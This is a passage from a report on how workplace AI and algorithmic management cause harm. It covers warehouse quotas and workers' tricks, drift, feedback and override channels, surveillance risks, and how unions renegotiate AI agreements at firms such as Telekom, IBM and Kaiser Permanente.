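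Cheon and Erickson explain why people put such effort into this by drawing on sociologist Michael Burawoy's 1979 study of a factory where he worked. Burawoy and his coworkers treated beating the production quota as a game. Winning made a dull job bearable and gave them a sense of control, but it also meant working harder for the company. He called such practices "work games" and argued that anyone who plays one accepts its rules.

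Cheon and Erickson find the same mixture of resistance and consent at Amazon, and sort workers' tricks by how much consent they involve. In most, workers exploit a weakness in the measurement while still pursuing a high rate. In others, they break a rule out of managers' sight, such as by sitting on a case of bottled water because their workstation has no chair. In a few, they avoid the system altogether, for example by faking their location to clock in from elsewhere.

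Tricks can shift harm to other people, since whoever receives the scattered route has to walk further and may miss the target. They can also distort the evidence managers use to judge whether the system works. If a manager took rates achieved with printed barcodes as proof of what a picker can do on foot, the next target could be impossible for anyone who doesn't know the trick. Cheon and Erickson do not report that this has happened.

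Burawoy's work gives employers good reason to expect that workers will adapt to a quota. But it is hard to predict which tricks they will use or who will suffer from them, because workers find tricks by experimenting with the finished system. They also refine these tricks where designers are unlikely to look. Amazon's warehouse workers, for example, mostly learned tricks from online forums, since the pace and layout of the warehouses left little chance to talk to colleagues.

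Cheon had no access to the warehouses, and people who join online forums about their jobs may have stronger views than those who do not. Without managers' accounts or company records, Cheon and Erickson cannot show how common each problem was, but they have much better evidence of how the problems arise.

### Conditions and uses change

Drift is a change in a system's behaviour or accuracy caused by changes in its data, surroundings or software. A system can become less suitable as the workplace changes, even if the vendor never updates it. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reality Check* that standard tests of AI models, which use fixed sets of questions, are poorly suited to finding such problems. These tests measure immediate results, such as whether an answer is accurate. They can miss failures that depend on a particular setting or develop over time, and they reveal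 little about how people act on a system's output.

Their argument is general, and documented workplace cases are hard to find, but the shop example can show how drift might work. Suppose a rival closes and afternoon trade doubles. A program that forecasts from last year's sales keeps scheduling two people where the shop needs four. Queues form and some customers leave without buying anything, so the new sales figures also understate demand. The two people at the tills can tell within a week that the forecasts are too low, but the forecasts may look fairly accurate to the vendor, who compares them with recorded sales.

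Some changes in conditions are predictable. Amazon knows when its peak season falls, and a trial in a quiet month would be a poor guide to working at 420 items an hour. An employer that tests only in a quiet month can't blame drift for problems that appear during the December peak.

People can also start using a system for new purposes after launch. Amazon's tracking records allow managers to monitor productivity and correct mistakes, but one interviewee said some managers used them to watch particular people constantly. Another said managers edited the records to improve their own results. Those results are measured as volume divided by hours worked, so a team that handles 12,000 items in 60 hours scores 200. If its manager moves ten of those hours to another category, the score rises to 240, although nobody has worked faster.

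Designers can anticipate misuse by listing everything the software permits, but they have a harder time predicting which permitted uses managers will adopt. That depends on the pressures managers face, including the scores they themselves receive.

### Several systems act together

Employers tend to buy and test tools one at a time, but staff use them together. One of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees said that when the conveyor lines stop, the tracking system still counts the missed shipments against her. Another described scanners that log people out without warning. Such faults can leave gaps that look like time off task. An occasional conveyor stop is an ordinary nuisance, and the tracker may count missed shipments correctly, but together they harm the worker because the tracker has no information about the conveyor.

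Something similar can happen in call centres. *Angry callers, complex calls* (Isaacs, 2026) describes customers who reach a human agent already frustrated because a chatbot failed to help them. AI may also be monitoring the agent's work. If the employer scores the mood of each call, as Bahala's does, the agent can lose points for the chatbot's failure. Separate tests might show that the chatbot resolves many enquiries and that the scoring software recognises anger, but the employer would not learn from either test how the two systems affect agents when used together.

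*S. Korea* (Lee, 2026) reports a union survey of 168 South Korean call-centre workers whose employers had introduced AI. Of these workers, 60.8% said their conditions had worsened, and daily complaints had risen from 8.55 to 10.08. The survey cannot separate the effect of AI from that of other changes, such as staffing. Only 23.7% had expected AI to improve their conditions, so an employer that asked beforehand would probably have heard doubts. But workers may misremember their expectations once they know the outcome.

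### A harm that careful negotiation missed

A German case helps show whether harms appear late only where employers want close control and workers have little say, as in Amazon's warehouses. Its managers had other aims and negotiated before they began. In *Between control and participation*, Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling (2025) studied a logistics company with more than 10,000 employees, which they call LogisticsCorp. They conducted 16 interviews, mostly with managers, engineers and data scientists at the company and its software supplier. They also observed the system's introduction at one site for two days, joined two workshops and examined internal documents.

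Managers at head office wanted to know why some processes ran more slowly than others. The supplier provided sensors, some fixed and some worn by workers. Each recorded 3,000 to 4,000 data points a second for two weeks. Software identified movements such as walking, bending and lifting, and calculated walking distances, waiting times and the share of movements that strained the body.

The company prepared more thoroughly than many would. A committee of its central works council checked the plans against data protection law, and the supplier commissioned an independent report. Four sites tried the system after their local works councils consented. Managers and the works councils then agreed to make participation voluntary, keep the data anonymous, and ban both the use of the data to monitor individuals and the taking of measurements during breaks. The agreement also prohibited real-time monitoring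 of workers, which the software made possible.

Krzywdzinski and colleagues found that managers sought to improve processes without monitoring individuals or raising performance targets. Engineers proposed shorter walking routes, packaging machines where work was piling up, and new racks where people had to bend or reach too much. Managers promised not to cut jobs. The negotiation seems to have prevented the harms that critics of algorithmic management usually raise.

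Workers nevertheless lost influence. Managers needed their cooperation during the measurement. Engineers asked workers which steps caused trouble, and knew from experience that those who distrusted the sensors would leave them off or deliberately slow down. Once the data had been collected, managers no longer needed this cooperation. Engineers from head office went through about 500 charts in a typical project and worked out improvements with data scientists and local managers. Workers, some of whom called themselves "lab rats", took no part, and the company held no workshops where they could have contributed.

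Krzywdzinski and colleagues conclude that knowledge about the work had moved to head office, and that managers now had less need to involve the people doing it. This harm came from the system's success, because anyone who wanted to know about the work had less need to ask a worker as the sensors captured it better.

The harm could in principle have been foreseen. In 1988 the scholar Shoshana Zuboff had already described how managers could use digital tools either to share knowledge with employees or to keep it to themselves. LogisticsCorp consulted widely, but the negotiators focused on privacy, monitoring and the purpose of the measurements, and the agreement gave workers no role in interpreting the results. The harm is therefore best classed as unasked. Krzywdzinski and colleagues now advise employee representatives to demand a role for workers in using the data, as well as protection from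 surveillance.

Evidence from one company cannot show how common this is. The researchers spoke to workers only informally and had no measure of the workers' influence before the sensors arrived, so workers may never have had some of the influence they appear to have lost. The pattern may extend beyond this company, though, since the supplier's managers could not name any customer that used the technology to give workers more power.

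### The case for acting before launch

Advocates of prevention can accept nearly all of this evidence and still argue that employers should prevent these harms before launch. Burawoy wrote about quotas, and Zuboff about centralised knowledge, decades before these systems existed. In its study of workers in India, sub-Saharan Africa and the United States, Partnership on AI concluded that the harms of workplace AI repeat or extend those of earlier technologies, and so should be possible to anticipate. If that is right, an employer that waits for feedback is letting people get hurt to learn what it could have learned from existing research.

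Safety specialists have long favoured "prevention through design", removing a hazard while designing the equipment or process instead of protecting people from it later. A page from the CDC, the American public health agency, applies the principle to workplace AI by considering how to eliminate risks before deployment. The Open University of Catalonia reports that its researcher Baraza similarly wants designers to anticipate new situations and apply preventive criteria instead of waiting until the damage is done. The legal scholars Atkinson and Collins think algorithmic management threatens many human rights at work, beyond privacy and equality. They want action before launch because a lawsuit comes only after the harm.

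Late correction is also likely to cost more. By the time complaints arrive, the employer has paid for the system, trained people to use it and arranged other work around it. It may also have lost the staff who knew the old method. Good figures for workplace AI are lacking, so the typical extra cost is unknown. Some harms cannot be undone by correcting the system, such as a back injury that a worker suffered before the employer lowered the picking rate.

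The German Trade Union Confederation (DGB) has turned the preventive approach into a procedure it calls "good work by design". Under this plan, set out in *Künstliche Intelligenz (KI) für Gute Arbeit* (2020), workers and their representatives take part from the moment the employer defines the system's purpose. The employer and the workforce first agree on goals and identify where those goals conflict. They then set requirements for the vendor, which has to explain the system's criteria in a document like the leaflet that comes with medicine. Next, they set rules on personal data and assess the likely effects on jobs, workload, skills and freedom to make decisions. They also decide how far the system may direct people, and a human must always make the final decision in matters such as dismissal.

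A procedure like this could have caught several of the harms described above. Asking which tasks involve no scanning would have identified the trainers, and asking how workers' freedom to make decisions would change might have exposed the problem at LogisticsCorp. Outsiders can also catch risks early. Mondaq's *Analysis of work related stress using AI* describes how Italy's data protection authority warned a start-up that its software for analysing employees' stress would probably break the law if employers could see the results. The authority had found no violation, but it could tell from the product's design what an employer might learn.

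The table suggests how far preparation can go for each source of harm.

| Source of harm | What preparation can catch | What may appear only in use |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy measures | Tasks that the measure counts wrongly | How people behave once the score affects their pay or job |
| Work without a record | Tasks that staff can list when someone asks | Small habits and favours that nobody thinks to mention |
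| Adaptation | Strong incentives to game a target | The actual tricks, and who bears their cost |
| Drift | Seasonal peaks and planned changes | Unexpected changes in customers, staff or software |
| Spreading use | Everything the software permits | Which of those uses managers adopt |
| Combined systems | Conflicts between tools already in place | Rare faults, and conflicts with tools the employer buys later |

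Employers can learn much of what is in the middle column by asking the right people the right questions, so better preparation would considerably reduce the number of harms they miss. The right-hand column mostly covers how people respond to a finished system and what happens around it afterwards, which an employer can guess at before launch but cannot observe.

### Why advocates of prevention still want later checks

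Preventive assessment also has practical limits. According to the CDC, employers, workers and safety specialists would find it technically burdensome to learn how to verify for themselves that an AI system is safe. They could share the work with developers, or rely on independent audits and certificates. But a design flaw may not cause problems until the system is deployed, and even then the problem may be hard to trace to its source in the software.

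The final step of the DGB's plan provides for trial periods, evaluation and readjustment, with a feedback system for affected employees and possibly a complaints office. Because AI systems change, the DGB also suggests "living agreements", which the parties review together and amend as they gain experience. Rolf (2023), a researcher at the University of Sussex who advises on union bargaining, describes a process that starts with an investigation of the workplace before the purchase and ends with a stage of continuing feedback, adjustment and intervention.

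Early assessment makes these later checks more useful. If an employer writes down before launch that pickers should walk no more than 12 kilometres a shift and take all their breaks, anyone can compare that with what happens three months later. Without a written expectation, a picker who reports walking 16 kilometres must first persuade the employer that this is a problem.

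## What feedback can reveal and what it misses

In this proposal, feedback is information about a running system's effects that comes from the people affected and reaches someone who can act on it. If a picker tells her team leader that she walks 16 kilometres a shift, and the team leader sympathises but does nothing, her employer has received no feedback in this sense. The second premise, that affected people can report harms, therefore depends on everyone who handles the report as well as on the picker.

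AI developers also use the word "feedback" for data that trains a model. When a clerk clicks the thumbs-down button under an AI assistant's answer, the developer may use the click to make later answers more like the ones people prefer. This can happen without anyone reading the rating or finding out what was wrong. If the clerk clicked because checking the assistant's letters keeps her at work until seven, nobody can tell that from the click. An employer that points to a rating button as proof that it listens to staff should be able to say who reads the ratings and what that person can change.

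### What each channel can show

| Channel | What it can show | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Performance logs | Pace, errors and waiting times for everyone the system tracks | Pain, stress, work that leaves no record, and reasons |
| Incident and near-miss reports | Single events in detail, including accidents that almost happened | Harm that builds up slowly |
| Surveys | Roughly how common a problem is, if enough people answer honestly | Causes, and problems nobody thought to ask about |
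| Overrides and workarounds | Where people's judgement differs from the software's | Why it differs, and harm to people who cannot override anything |
| Individual appeals | Whether one decision was wrong, and what the software did not know | Patterns across many decisions |
| Elected representatives | Patterns across staff, and complaints nobody wants to sign | Small groups of staff, and technical causes |

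Logs are useful for checking what people report, though they are not strictly feedback because they come from the system. They also cover staff who would never complain. A log could confirm the picker's 16 kilometres but not her knee pain.

Incident reports work best for sudden events. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends them for AI because government monitoring in other fields already detects medical complications, equipment malfunctions and near misses. A near miss is an event that could have hurt someone but did not, such as routing software sending a forklift down an aisle where people are working. Reporting it alerts an employer to the danger before anyone is injured. However, people do not yet agree on what to report for AI. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) identifies gaps between how existing frameworks define, monitor and report incidents.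 A schedule that wears someone out over six months is hard to report as an incident because the harm did not happen on a particular day.

Large collections of reports can still reveal patterns. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) used a language model to extract the traits of the AI systems in 1,524 incident reports, covering 171 work tasks. It compared these with the traits preferred by 202 workers who knew the tasks, and attributed 83% of the incidents to a mismatch. Most often, workers wanted a precise, insightful or personal system, and the one in the incident was basic, simple or general. It is hard to tell how many of these incidents the mismatch caused, because many systems that never led to an incident may be just as far from what workers want.

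Some problems come to light without a formal reporting channel. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of a fault in ChatGPT's personality that individual users drew attention to because it was serious and widespread. A scheduling rule that hurts only the parents in one shop will not attract as many complaints. The paper therefore proposes a standing mechanism for people to report harm they believe a particular system has caused them, so that someone can study the reports together.

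Surveys reach people who would never file a report, but they can give a very different impression from other channels. In a New York Times investigation of Amazon, carried by the NZ Herald in 2021, company officials cited internal surveys showing high satisfaction among warehouse staff, but the reporters read the warehouses' feedback boards and found that workers regularly posted concerns. Both sources could be accurate if most staff were content and a minority had serious problems. People with a grievance are also more likely to post on a board, and people who doubt that a survey is anonymous may give safe answers.

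Opinions also depend on what staff believe about a system. In a warehouse experiment described by UCLA Anderson Review, Bai, Dai and colleagues led some workers to believe that an algorithm had set their workload. Those workers rated the process as fairer than did workers who thought a person had set it, according to the business school site Olin Blog, which reports 108 daily questionnaires from the trial. Dennis Zhang, one of the researchers, limited the finding to "simple settings". The finding suggests that a good fairness score can reflect workers' beliefs about who or what assigned the work, as well as how the work was divided.

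### Overrides and workarounds

People also show what they think of a system by departing from its instructions. At the Chinese retailer Alibaba, software tells warehouse workers which items to pack in which box and in what order. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages and that this slowed packing.

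They propose two explanations. In an "information deviation", the worker knows something the software does not and has a better solution. For instance, a packer might know that a soft toy will squash into a smaller space. In a "complexity deviation", the worker cannot follow the instruction exactly or would rather not, perhaps because the items fit the box in only one fiddly arrangement. The record of a packer taking a different box may look the same in either case.

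Sun and colleagues then trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. They tested this by randomly assigning orders to the new algorithm or to Alibaba's original one. Among the packages the model flagged, workers switched to a larger box 23.8% of the time under the new algorithm and 29.5% under the old one. Average packing time for these packages fell by 4.5%.

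Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that the redesign caused the improvement. The result shows that an employer can learn from workers' behaviour even when nobody has complained. But the workers' choices served mainly as training data, and the researchers decided what those choices meant. The measured gains were in box choice and speed, which don't show whether the packers found the work any easier.

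An employer can also treat departures from a system's recommendations as disobedience. Amazon has been testing software that recommends how many people each part of a warehouse needs. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, which summarises a Business Insider investigation, reports that managers kept overriding it. The managers complained that the software pulled people away from urgent work and ignored individual workers' skills, so they were claiming to have information that it lacked.

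IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自動化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of the same investigation, quotes an internal document in which Amazon's planners instead argued that nobody could really measure the algorithm's accuracy unless managers had to follow it. Their stated aim for 2026 was to enforce its use. This was reasonable, since a recommendation that managers always override never gets a fair test. Some sites had also hidden staff hours by editing time records, which would make the data less reliable. But if Amazon prevents overrides, it also loses a way to learn where the software is wrong. A company spokesperson disputed the story's premise and described a pilot at a few American warehouses in which managers still make the final decision and staff feedback helps improve the software.

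Amazon could settle part of this disagreement with a trial like Alibaba's, requiring managers to follow the software on some randomly chosen shifts, allowing overrides on others, and comparing injuries and missed breaks as well as output. The better policy may depend on the circumstances. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* summarises research at a large retailer, where managers improved forecasts by overriding them when past data were scarce or conditions uncertain, but could make forecasts worse when they were under pressure from others or had the wrong incentives.

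Feedback from overrides also comes only from people with the power to make them. Pickers who cannot change their targets resort to workarounds, which are harder to learn from because, like the tricks at Amazon, they work best when managers do not notice them. A picker who explains her trick may help the designers but lose the five minutes' rest it gave her.

### Appeals and representatives

An appeal can supply facts about one case that the software lacked. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management about the AI systems they used. Bank staff had to explain loan refusals that the software had decided. Some had heard from customers whose bankruptcies followed a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. The staff understood the problem but had little opportunity to record it in the software.

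Appeals are poorly suited to other complaints. A worker at a multinational chain wondered why the scheduling system always put the same colleague at the bar, and whether speed was really the reason. No single shift was obviously wrong, so appealing one day's schedule would achieve little. Investigating the pattern would require several months of assignments for the whole team and the criteria behind them. A right to have a person review a decision therefore helps this worker less than it helps the loan applicant.

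Lee and colleagues also found that such systems can weaken the informal channels staff already have. Workers who used to discuss their assignments with a manager had fewer chances to do so, and people had to explain themselves only when they departed from the software's output. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common this is, but employers should check whether new software has replaced the conversations in which people used to raise problems.

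Elected representatives can hear from many people and raise a pattern without naming anyone. The most detailed review of this channel is *Worker participation and representation* (Molina, Caprile and colleagues, 2024), a study for EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. It reviews 34 documents and a set of case examples on AI that manages workers. It looks at psychosocial risks, which are features of work, such as its pace or a lack of control, that can harm mental or physical health.

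They identify three obstacles for representatives. First, the software blends into ordinary work, so people may not realise it is affecting them. Second, representatives often cannot see how a system reaches its decisions, and would lack the technical knowledge to judge it if they could. Third, employers have more power than workers, especially in small firms without representatives, where workers may be afraid to object.

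One of their cases, a large Danish manufacturer, comes close to what advocates of feedback have in mind. The company wanted to use smartwatches to allocate tasks, and management and workers' representatives agreed to introduce them gradually. A few volunteers tested the watches and reported to management, the shop steward and the health and safety representatives. The company also talked to other employees, some of whom found the watches stressful. It then slowly introduced them on other parts of the production line, but only for workers willing to wear one.

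The volunteers' reports alone might have been too favourable, since people who dislike being tracked are less likely to volunteer. Talking to people who had not volunteered helped correct for this. But workers knew little about what data the company collected or how managers used it, so their feedback was much less useful for privacy than for stress, which they could feel.

Molina and colleagues give no estimate of how much representation reduces harm. Their cases come from documents and one interview with a researcher, and the Danish company had strong unions and a history of cooperation. Representatives can also overlook part of the workforce. Agency staff may have no vote, and a representative who works days may hear little about the night shift. A simple check is to compare the people who have given feedback with the staff list by shift, contract and task.

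### From a complaint to a change

A report has to pass through six steps before it helps anyone, whichever channel it arrives by. For the picker, those steps might be as follows.

1. Notice: she realises that she is walking further than she used to.
2. Record: she or a colleague writes down the dates and routes where others can find them.
3. Link to a cause: someone compares her routes with the log of changes, and finds that they grew longer after a software update in March.
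4. Decide: a person with the authority to change the routing considers the evidence and gives reasons for acting or not acting.
5. Change: an administrator alters the setting, or the vendor alters the software.
6. Report back: the picker hears what happened, and someone checks whether the distances have fallen.

The loop can fail at any of these steps. The bank staff could not record what their customers told them. It is hard to link harm to a cause without a log of changes, or when several systems are involved. Two of the most common problems in the OECD survey were unclear accountability and software whose logic managers could not follow. These problems affect the third and fourth steps, which are probably the weakest in many workplaces, although the survey had no direct questions about feedback.

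Even excellent evidence can stop at the fourth step. The US Senate HELP Committee, which covers health and labour, investigated injuries in Amazon's warehouses and found that an internal study, Project Soteria, was the company's first causal analysis of them, and that Amazon declined to adopt its recommendations for reducing them. Another survey would have added little, because the company already had the information. Some employers have joint committees that receive reports, but a committee without authority over the settings can't make the changes those reports call for.

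### Complaints that turn out to be mistaken

Employers may worry that staff will blame software for anything they dislike. The best figures on this come from an emergency call centre in Nashville. In *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI*, Chen and Ma (2026) describe a system they built with the city to train call-takers. It simulates a caller, then checks how the trainee handled the call against 1,651 requirements. Over six months, 190 people used it in 1,120 sessions.

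Administrators, IT staff, trainers, quality staff, call-takers and trainees took part in weekly meetings with the researchers, 27 in all. The meetings changed the researchers' priorities. They had concentrated on covering more types of emergency, but after trying an early version of the system, the centre's experts realised that the variety of callers mattered more. A heart attack reported by a calm native speaker trains different skills from one reported by someone panicking in a second language. Nobody had managed to explain this before there was a working system to react to.

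Trainees could also report errors at any time. The centre's quality staff compared each report with the recording and the activity log before a developer changed anything. They found that 28.24% of the reported "system errors" were the trainee's own mistakes. One trainee complained of getting no credit for verifying an address, but the recording showed that the trainee had asked for the address and never confirmed it. If the developers had accepted the complaint, they would have removed a correct check from the training.

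The figure is a reason to check reports but not to dismiss them, since the reviewers did not blame the trainee for the other 72%. Chen and Ma attribute the mistaken reports to stress. This is plausible because disputes became more common as the simulated calls became harder, but their evidence does not rule out simpler explanations, such as unclear instructions. The reviewers also judged each report against the centre's own rules, which is a good way to find out whether software applied a rule correctly but cannot show whether the rule is reasonable.

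Complaints about the tone of the system's reports were also worth acting on, even though the software had made no error. The original reports listed everything a trainee had missed, which people found discouraging. The researchers kept the scenarios just as difficult but added what each trainee had done well to the reports. Among people given the hardest scenarios, the share of sessions completed rose from 76% to 89%. There was no comparison group, so practice or other changes may explain part of the rise.

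Conditions in Nashville were favourable because the system handled only simulated calls and trainees could opt out without penalty. Workers whose pay or job depends on a system's score have more to lose by disputing it, and more reason to blame the software for a poor result.

### Why silence proves little

When few complaints arrive, an employer may conclude that a system is harmless. Suppose a system harms 20 of a company's 400 workers, and each of them has a probability of 0.1 of reporting it in a given quarter. The company should expect 20 × 0.1 = 2 reports. If people decide independently, the chance of receiving none is

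(1 − 0.1)²⁰ = 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, or 12%.

If the probability of reporting is only 0.02, the company should expect 0.4 reports per quarter. The chance of receiving none is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about two quarters out of three would pass without a report even though the harm continued.

The same formula shows how much harm a quarter without reports can rule out. If each harmed person has a 0.1 probability of reporting, the chance of receiving no reports falls below 5% once the system harms 29 people. If the probability is 0.02, it takes 149 people, more than a third of the workforce. A lack of reports is even less informative if reports depend on one another, for example because everyone affected works for the same intimidating manager.

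The number of reports is also a poor measure of progress. If an employer makes reporting safer and the probability that a problem is reported rises from 0.02 to 0.1, expected reports increase fivefold even if the amount of harm stays the same. A manager whose bonus depends on a low number of complaints has an incentive to prevent that improvement.

Fear of reprisal is one likely reason for a low reporting probability. A worker may expect worse shifts, a bad reference or dismissal if she complains, and the system she complains about may be the one that allocates shifts. Apart from Molina and colleagues' remark about small firms, the studies described here offer little direct evidence of how much this fear reduces reports about AI. It still matters because, as the calculation shows, an employer cannot tell from the number of complaints whether workers are content or afraid to complain.

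Fatigue has a similar effect, because people who have answered three surveys without seeing any change have less reason to answer a fourth. Suppose 100 of the 400 workers reply to a survey and 10 of them report harm. The share of all workers harmed could be anywhere from 2.5%, if nobody else was harmed, to 77.5%, if everyone who did not reply was harmed. Neither extreme is likely, but the replies alone are not enough to narrow the range.

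An employer can reduce both problems by having someone the staff trust interview a small random sample of workers. If this person interviews 40 workers each quarter and they all answer honestly, there is about an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 who were harmed will be among them. That is about the same as the chance of receiving at least one report if each harmed worker had a 0.1 probability of reporting, and each worker would be interviewed only once every two and a half years on average. However, an employee who is afraid to complain may also be afraid to answer honestly.

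Regular reviews also help, because they do not depend on someone complaining. *AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, advises teams to decide before launch when they will reassess a system, based on how seriously it could affect people.

### When feedback becomes surveillance

Employers can also learn from feedback who is unhappy. In 2026 a Canadian labour case made public internal Amazon documents about the risk of union activity at its warehouses. *Amazon's Organizing Map* (Press, 2026) describes a spreadsheet of 2024 data that scores each site from 100 to 900, with a lower score meaning a greater risk. It also records workers' complaints at each site, which at a warehouse in Rock Tavern, New York, included pay, time off in bad weather and a shortage of scanners and batteries. The entry for that warehouse also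 names the union groups active there.

According to Novara Media's *Amazon ‘Uses AI in Warehouses to Predict Whether Workers Will Join Unions’* (2026), Amazon calls the tool Atlas, and the material advises managers to listen to workers' concerns without "over-sympathising". Amazon denies using Atlas to counter unions. A spokesperson said it is used to find out where staff need more support, works only at the level of whole sites, and does not track individuals' opinions or union membership.

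Even if Amazon's account is accurate, workers have reason to be cautious about reporting problems. One manager might use a list of complaints to order more batteries, while another might use it to predict a strike. A worker who reports a battery shortage cannot tell how the report will be used. If workers suspect that their complaints will be used to predict strikes, fewer will report problems, and the employer will hear less about faults that everyone wants to fix.

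Reports collected only by site can still identify people. In a shop with six employees, a complaint about evening shifts from "a parent of young children" may point to one person. Staff representatives could collect the reports themselves and pass on only totals, but these would omit the dates, routes and shifts needed to trace the picker's long walks to the March update. Those same details would also let her manager work out who complained.

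## How renegotiation works and how it differs from consultation

Even if the picker's report about her longer walks reaches a manager who believes it and can change the software, the manager may leave her target the same. Renegotiation limits the manager's freedom to do that.

Consultation and renegotiation differ in what happens when the two sides disagree. In a consultation, the employer's choice takes effect, however long and friendly the discussions were. In a renegotiation, a change needs the consent of a union or works council, or a ruling from a neutral third party. The two sides need not be equally powerful, and the employer will usually know more about the software.

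### One complaint handled in four ways

The warehouse's target is 120 items an hour, which allows 30 seconds per item. Before the March update, the picker averaged 28 seconds, including 8 seconds of walking. The new routes add 6 seconds of walking, so each item takes her 34 seconds and she can pick only about 106 an hour. At that pace, the 960 items expected in eight hours of picking would take her just over nine hours. She and several colleagues skip breaks to keep up, and they complain.

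An analyst could treat the complaint as a technical matter, check the logs, see that walking times have risen and lower the target to 105 the same afternoon. No other procedure would help the pickers as quickly. But the analyst alone decides what counts as a fault. If a quarter of the pickers still reach 120, she may conclude that nothing is wrong, and even if she lowers the target, she can raise it again before Christmas.

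If a manager has warned the picker about her rate, she can appeal. She shows that her routes have grown longer, and the manager withdraws the warning. The target stays at 120, so each colleague who is warned has to appeal separately. Colleagues who met it by skipping breaks have no warning to appeal.

In a consultation, management presents the figures to staff representatives, who ask for a target of 100. Management listens, explains that customers expect next-day delivery, and sets the target at 115. The representatives may have improved the decision, since management might otherwise have kept 120, but they cannot stop the target of 115 from taking effect.

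A target can be renegotiated only if it is part of an agreement, for example with a works council. The routing update triggers a clause that lets either side reopen the agreement. Management again proposes 115 and the representatives 100, but neither figure takes effect until both sides accept it or an arbitrator chooses it. They might settle on 105, with a rule that lowers the target whenever routes get longer. They might also settle on 115 and a bonus, and people would then probably keep skipping breaks. Renegotiation gives staff influence over the outcome, but they may not use it to remove the harm.

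| Procedure | Who decides | What can change | If people disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical tuning | An analyst or manager | A setting | The analyst's or manager's choice takes effect |
| Individual appeal | A manager or reviewer | One decision about one person | The reviewer's decision stands |
| Consultation | The employer, after hearing staff | Any setting or use | The employer's choice takes effect |
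| Renegotiation | Both sides, or a neutral third party | Any setting or use the agreement covers | The agreed way out of deadlock applies |

The distinction between consultation and renegotiation is less clear in practice. A union that can credibly threaten a strike may win a compromise in a meeting that is formally a consultation. A works council with a right to refuse may still approve everything because it does not understand the software. The procedures can also support one another, since five successful appeals about the same routes are good evidence for reopening the target.

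### Information and outside experts

People cannot ask to renegotiate a setting they do not know about, so a working procedure starts with a right to information. Three agreements show how much this right can vary.

Deutsche Telekom uses software from Eightfold to match people with vacancies and internal projects. *KI-unterstützte Prozesse im Personalmanagement* (Bargmann, 2025) describes the pilot agreement on its use. Management and the group works council, which represents staff across the company, reached the agreement in early 2024 after 20 days of talks. The software compares each person's job titles, experience, education and skills with the job's requirements and gives recruiters a score. The software may not use data such as age, sex or disability, although the system stores them, and people make the final decision.

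IBM's German holding company, with about 7,000 employees, has had a framework agreement for AI systems in general since 2020. *KI verstehen, bewerten und begrenzen* (Seibold and Grasy, 2022) explains that management must answer a structured list of questions about each system. The group works council then places the system in one of five risk classes. Low-risk systems go on a list on the company's internal website, and riskier ones need detailed rules. The agreement bans systems in the highest class, such as software that makes decisions about individual employees' jobs, though management resisted this ban for a long time.

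Kaiser Permanente, an American health insurer and hospital operator, reached its agreement with the Alliance of Health Care Unions in August 2025. The Alliance represents about 62,000 of Kaiser's more than 240,000 employees. Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026) observed the talks and report on them in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*. Union negotiators repeatedly asked for an inventory of the AI tools already in use. Managers replied that this might not be feasible, because regions and departments bought software separately. The managers may have been right, but without an inventory the unions can ask to discuss only the tools they know about.

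Even when representatives know about a system, they may depend on the employer for evidence about it. Telekom's management surveys users and passes the results to the works council. Outside firms audit Eightfold's algorithm for bias every year, and the council receives summaries. The council also wants its own login so that it can check the system directly. Management objects that works councils hardly use the logins they already have, and Bargmann accepts that many council members still lack the technical skills.

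A works council sometimes has to ask for useful information that nobody has compiled. Telekom employees can register their interest in projects, but no report counts how often they do so without ever being chosen. Giovanni Suriano, who chairs the works council's IT committee, plans to raise this in the review because such a report could reveal structural problems. He also says that management has sometimes called a request technically impossible when the function was available under a different licence. In such a case, the council needs someone who knows the product, or direct contact with the vendor.

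The IBM council managed without outside experts because three of its negotiators were software developers. Few unions have such expertise, and Euronews (2025) reports that unions lack the money to hire algorithm specialists. *Collective Bargaining Practices on AI and Algorithmic Management in European Services Sectors* (Brunnerová, Ceccon and colleagues) found that 19% of the unions surveyed bargained over a right to advice from an external data expert, and another 60% wanted to. An agreement that grants this right should settle who pays for the expert, since otherwise only well-funded unions can use it.

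### Review dates and triggering events

A review clause reopens an agreement on a set date or when a named event occurs. With a set date, nobody has to complain first or justify asking for a meeting.

Telekom's agreement goes further than setting a date for discussion, because it covers only a pilot, with a separate end date for each module of the software. The pilot must not predetermine whether the software becomes permanent, which depends on an evaluation and new negotiations. Bargmann calls the transition from pilot to permanent use a *Sollbruchstelle*, an engineering term for a point where a part is designed to break. At that transition, the works council can seek different rules or, at least formally, the removal of the whole system.

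A review on a fixed date can come too early. IBM and its works council had planned to adjust their framework after a year. Seibold and Grasy found that it was still unchanged in late 2022, because IBM had introduced only low-risk systems in Germany and the rules for riskier ones had not yet been used. The first review of a rule should therefore come after someone has had to apply it.

Agreements can name events that trigger renegotiation, which helps when changes happen before a scheduled date. In the warehouse, these could be a software update that affects routes, a new use of the pick rates, or a rise in average walking distance above 12 kilometres a shift for two weeks. Walking distance is a better trigger than the number of complaints because a manager cannot keep it low by discouraging people from speaking up, but using it requires the employer to share the logs. Bargmann argues that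 regular software releases make agreements outdated faster, so works councils need standing negotiating teams instead of ones that disband after signing.

Norway has applied the principle to much of its private sector. The 2018–2021 national agreement between the employers' confederation NHO and the union confederation LO covered "control measures", which include electronic monitoring. According to Brunnerová and colleagues, it obliged local managers and union representatives to evaluate these measures at regular intervals. Either side could also ask for a local agreement on their design and use. This gave staff a reason to meet about existing systems as well as new ones, but "regular" could mean every six months or every five years unless the local parties set the interval.

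### Interim rules, deadlock and expiry

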